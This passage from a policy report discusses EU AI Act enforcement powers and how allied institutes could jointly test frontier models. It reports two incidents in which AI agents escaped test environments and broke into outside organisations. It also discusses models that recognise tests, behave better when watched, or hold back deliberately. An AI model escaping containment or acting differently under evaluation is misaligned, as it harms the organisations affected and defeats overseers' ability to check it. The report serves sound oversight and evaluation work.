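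*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while the model is running. Testers may receive every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the Commission can make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

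If a test raises serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers a remedy first, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case, but it needs preliminary evidence that the developer broke the Act, so a worrying test score alone would not be enough. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

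The EU lacks staff more than it lacks powers. Shortly before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only those 40 worked on AI safety. The UK's AISI has roughly 100 employees and years of practice, but it cannot require anyone to provide a model. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, written for Britain's AI summit in 2023, let companies judge which safety practices suited them, and three years later developers could still refuse a British test. The AI Office and AISI would make good partners if they could find a legal way to work on the same model.

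In the United States, companies also choose whether to offer their models for testing. The 2026 executive order set up voluntary early access for American officials, but export controls allow the government to block foreigners' access. The June 2026 directive also applied to foreign nationals inside the country, so flying a Japanese tester to an office in San Francisco would not get around such an order. A joint scheme would need lasting American permission for named allied institutes, ideally with a notice period before the government could withdraw it.

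Japan, Canada and India have relied on lighter rules. Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that lets the government look into harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but sets no fines for ignoring the advice. Canada's main AI bill lapsed in January 2025, so the country's institute has depended on cooperation. India published guidelines in November 2025 that relied mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures. None of these measures gave a government a power like the EU's right to demand a model. India was also still outside the Network in July 2026, so its testers had less practice working with the others.

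Scott and Pan (2026) write in the Atlantic Council paper *Allies and partners* that many American allies are retreating from new AI regulation while trying to keep more control over data and computers at home. Some countries' strict laws on where companies may store data could complicate even a test between allies, for example if a team used real hospital records and then wanted to take its results home.

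Secrecy rules are a less obvious obstacle. The AI Act's *Article 78*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets the Commission share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU only if the two sides have an agreement that protects it adequately. AISI and CAISI test models but do not regulate, so it is unclear whether they would qualify. The article also leaves room for cross-border warnings, so the AI Office could probably tell the UK that a model was dangerous more easily than it could explain how it reached that conclusion.

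### Do the EU's powers reach research?

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 may determine how early the EU can intervene. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during a test and gained access to three outside organisations.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the European Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the two incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’*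 (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission says its panel of scientific experts also held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October.

By December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's sources. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open that month or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has five years from an offence to impose a fine, so a slow start would not rule out a fine.

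The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exemption for research. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, and legal experts have questioned whether the Commission has authority over them. The people who spoke to Bloomberg disagreed, suggesting that the companies might have failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

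The exemption has limits that could help the Commission. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company has had real-world effects. The developers would answer that they never meant the test to leave the laboratory. Lawyers could also argue that a developer puts a new model into service when it starts using the model for its own everyday work, even if no customer has seen it. Since leading developers now use their own agents to write most of their code, this reading would bring a lot of activity they consider internal under the Act.

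If the companies win, the EU will have strong powers over models on the market but will depend on goodwill for most pre-release testing, much as Britain does. If the Commission wins, the EU would gain some influence over how American laboratories contain their experiments, and Washington might object. Either way, allies planning a joint test have a practical reason to study the two incidents, because a test designed to find dangerous behaviour can cause harm if the agent escapes.

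### A joint test from start to finish

Suppose AISI, Japan's institute and the EU's AI Office want to test an American model six weeks before its release, and the developer and the US government have agreed. The partners would begin with **threat scenarios**, short descriptions of who might misuse the model, what resources they have and whom they could hurt. One scenario might be a criminal gang with an ordinary account and $10,000 that wants to shut down a hospital's network. Another might be an agent that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory without a human telling it to.

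The members of the international network have not agreed that every evaluation needs a scenario of this kind. One seems essential for a test that could delay a release, because governments need to know what a score means for actual people. Under the NAAIMES guidance, the partners would define exactly what they are measuring and leaving out, and explain how each task relates to the threat. They should also write down in advance what result would worry them, such as a novice with the model doing as well as a professional. If they waited until they saw the scores, a government that badly wanted the model could argue for a higher threshold.

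The teams would then go to a secure site at the developer's offices, so the developer would not have to send weights abroad and the staff who understand the model would be nearby. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from November 2026, describes a more extensive version called embedded evaluation, in which qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. They might read incident records or examine a model that the company has no plans to sell. The AI Office was to hold a workshop on this in January 2027, and its open questions included how long such access should last and how to settle disputes over widening a test.

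A developer can watch tests more easily when they take place at its own site. A company that could see a government's questions on biological weapons might train the model to refuse those questions without removing the underlying danger. The EU's solution is to switch off the developer's logging, but somebody has to keep a record in case a tester steals something or a result looks wrong. The partners could keep the logs themselves, on machines the company cannot read, and open them only if both sides agree there may have been a theft.

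Cryptography may help with some of these problems. *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies* (Bogdanov, 2023) describes methods that let several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps control of its own data. Bogdanov was writing about cyber threat warnings and health statistics, but allied testers could use them to find out whether they had discovered the same software flaw without showing each other their full lists of flaws. Running a whole frontier model this way would probably be much too slow.

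Each institute would send a separate team, which would choose its own tasks and attacks within the agreed scenarios and reach its verdict before talking to the other teams. The developer could answer technical questions but would not take part in scoring. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents several of the largest developers, says outside assessments can add "robust methodological independence" and supplement a company's own expertise.

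The EU's rules for appointing outside experts offer a fairly good checklist for independence. The Commission has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It also looks at the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months and at earlier work for the Commission. The developer can object to an expert but has to give reasons. For embedded testers, the AI Office is considering rotation and "cooling-off" periods. These make sense because a tester who has worked alongside the developer's staff for six months may find it harder to recommend delaying their launch.

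During testing, the teams would keep an agreed record of settings, covering the exact model version, the temperature, the token limit, the tools, the number of attempts and every set of instructions they tried. NAAIMES also recommends noting why testers made each change and how it affected the results. With a common record, the teams could much more quickly find what caused score differences like those in the Network's exercises.

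The record should also include proof that each task works. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires evidence that a human or a frontier model can complete at least one sample, and a manual check of the logs for technical failures. Without such checks, a team might report that a model cannot break into a hospital's network when the simulated network was offline. The partners would agree only on the form of the record, and each team could still choose the settings it thought would draw the best performance from the model.

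Once the verdicts are final, **graded disclosure** would give each group the information it needs to act and keep the rest private. The developer would receive the full attack transcripts because its engineers have to repair the faults. The three governments would get the verdicts and enough detail to judge them, and other members of the network would get the methods and any results that an attacker could not use. The public would get a summary naming the model and listing any access the developer had refused. If a team found a security flaw in real hospital software during testing, it would warn the software's maker immediately, before anyone wrote a report.

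Scott and Pan want the United States and Britain to share the results of their model tests with other countries, through systems that let partners examine findings and respond in real time. This would help with urgent warnings, but a large pool of detailed results would also be a good target for spies. Publishing reports will cause arguments too, and the AI Office has asked on what grounds a company should be able to delay or redact one. At the very least, a report should show where something is missing and whether the omission affects the conclusion, so that readers don't take a gap to mean that no problem was found.

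Finally, the teams would need a rule for handling disagreement. If the British team found the model dangerous and the other two did not, the teams would first compare their records, since the cause may be a broken tool or a low token limit. Each would then run the disputed task with the others' settings. If they still disagreed, they would publish both conclusions with reasons, rather than average them into a "moderately safe" rating that would hide the disagreement from governments that need to know about it.

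All of this takes more time than developers have usually given. When the Commission issues preliminary findings in a formal case, the developer gets at least 21 days to reply, whereas OpenAI gave AISI four days for its entire test of GPT-6.2 Astra. A joint scheme could use a shorter reply period, perhaps five working days, but even so, the six weeks in this example look generous by current standards. The developer would also have to promise to delay launch, up to a fixed limit, while the teams resolved a serious disagreement.

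### Accepting a test without accepting the decision

Three teams can't travel to California for every model, and most countries couldn't send even one team. Under **mutual recognition**, a country accepts another country's test as if its own experts had done it, but still decides for itself what to do about the result. The EU and the United States already do something similar with medicines. Each relies on the other's inspections of drug factories but decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

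Applied to AI, this would let Canada accept a British cyber test and spend its own testers' time on French-language safeguards. Countries that accept the same test results might still make different decisions. If the British test showed that a model could break into poorly defended networks, Canada might ask for a delay while its hospitals updated their software, and Japan might allow the release with closer monitoring.

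Recognition would require agreement on who is competent to test, and the EU has started working on this. According to the European Commission, developers can use outside evaluations to help show that they follow its code of practice for general-purpose models, and the AI Office is working out what qualifications and independence those evaluators need. If AISI met the requirements, a developer could itself give a British report to the AI Office. This would avoid part of the confidentiality problem, because the developer would be disclosing its own information.

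Some test results do not apply in other settings. ISED, Canada's industry department, wants evaluators to describe the context of a test well enough for readers to judge whether the results apply elsewhere. A score from English conversations is weak evidence of how the same model performs in Telugu, and results from testing a model alone may not apply to a hospital assistant built on it. Recognition should also lapse when the developer makes a substantial change. A year-long certificate for Mythos Preview would have been out of date within about a month.

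Countries that recognise each other's test results save money by avoiding duplicate tests, but they also lose the duplicates that catch mistakes. If thirty countries accept one British report, they are all relying on a single test. Allies could reasonably recognise each other's routine tests and keep at least two independent tests for the worst dangers.

### What a shared blind spot costs

The following example shows how much independence matters. Its figures are made up, because nobody has measured how often government testers miss a dangerous ability.

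Suppose three institutes test a dangerous model and each has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Now suppose that in half of all cases they share a blind spot, perhaps because they use the same set of tasks, so they either all catch the danger or all miss it. Each institute still misses 30% of dangers, but the chance that all three miss one is now (0.5 × 30%) + (0.5 × 2.7%), or 16.35%, about six times as high.

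Testers also raise false alarms. If each institute wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and the errors are again unrelated, at least one will flag a harmless model 14.3% of the time (1 − 0.95³). A developer that had to delay one in seven of its harmless models might well leave a voluntary scheme. The partners could instead require two of the three institutes to agree, which would cut false alarms to 0.7%. But a dangerous model would then get through whenever at least two institutes missed the problem, which would happen 21.6% of the time.

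| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous models missed, independent testers | Dangerous models missed, shared blind spot in half of cases | Harmless models flagged, independent testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institute tests alone | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three is enough | 2.7% | 16.35% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree | 21.6% | 25.8% | 0.7% |

If the partners shared a blind spot and used a two-thirds rule, they would miss 25.8% of dangers, only slightly fewer than one institute working alone, while paying for three tests. Most of the benefit of having three teams comes from the differences between them and from taking a warning seriously even when only one team raises it.

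A middle course would let any single alarm trigger a short review but block a release only if reviewers upheld the alarm. Suppose the testers are independent, and reviewers uphold 90% of correct alarms and dismiss 90% of false ones. The scheme would miss 12.4% of dangerous models and wrongly block 1.4% of harmless ones. This is a much better trade-off than the two-thirds rule, although one in seven harmless models would still have to wait for a review.

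The EU's scientific panel already uses different voting thresholds for different actions. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a third of its members can authorise a step towards requesting information from a developer, but a formal alert about a model needs a simple majority. After an alert, the Commission can demand information, test the model or request measures from the developer. It may also designate the model as a systemic risk, which gives the developer extra duties. A joint scheme could likewise require less support for asking questions than for stopping a launch.

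The example also shows the danger of the research monoculture that Thurnherr warned about. Each task, AI judge or simulated network that allies share can give them all the same blind spot, so pooling methods can weaken their ability to check one another's work. Even shared threat scenarios carry some of this risk, because three teams that prepare for criminals attacking hospitals may all overlook an agent that quietly falsifies hospital records. The partners could reserve perhaps a quarter of each team's time for dangers not on the agreed list.

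### When the model recognises the test

Separate teams can still share a blind spot if the model itself causes it. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, as a few of the agents in the Network's third exercise seemed to do. The clues might be an invented company name, an email inbox with only four messages or a task that looks too much like a published benchmark. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass in London, Tokyo and Brussels and then misbehave for an ordinary customer. In the illustrative example, this would make the three institutes more likely to miss the same problem, even if they had never shared test questions.

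The problem is worse when testers measure how a model behaves, such as whether it obeys an order to stop, than when they measure its skills. A good result on a behavior test may only show that the model behaves well when it thinks someone is checking. When AISI measures hacking skill, it tells the model to attack a simulated network and wants it to try its hardest, so it may not matter much whether the model knows the network is fake, though the model could still hold back deliberately.

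More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends tests that match real working conditions, with access through the same route that users have. The secure site at the developer's offices allows deep access, but it is very different from a customer's computer. The teams would probably need both a deep examination at the site and a second round of tests through ordinary accounts that the model can't easily connect with a government.

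Testers with deep access can also inspect a model's internal state, where they may find signs that it has recognised the test. They can then change that state to weaken the signs and see whether the model behaves differently. These methods are still unreliable, and few institutes have staff who can use them. The EU's rules give its testers the right to try them, whereas AISI has to ask the developer.

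The remaining check is to monitor the model after release. Subject to privacy rules, embedded testers could compare their results with the developer's incident records and logs of real use, and reopen a verdict if these did not match. The institute would need access after launch to do this, and without it would have no way of finding out that it had been misled.
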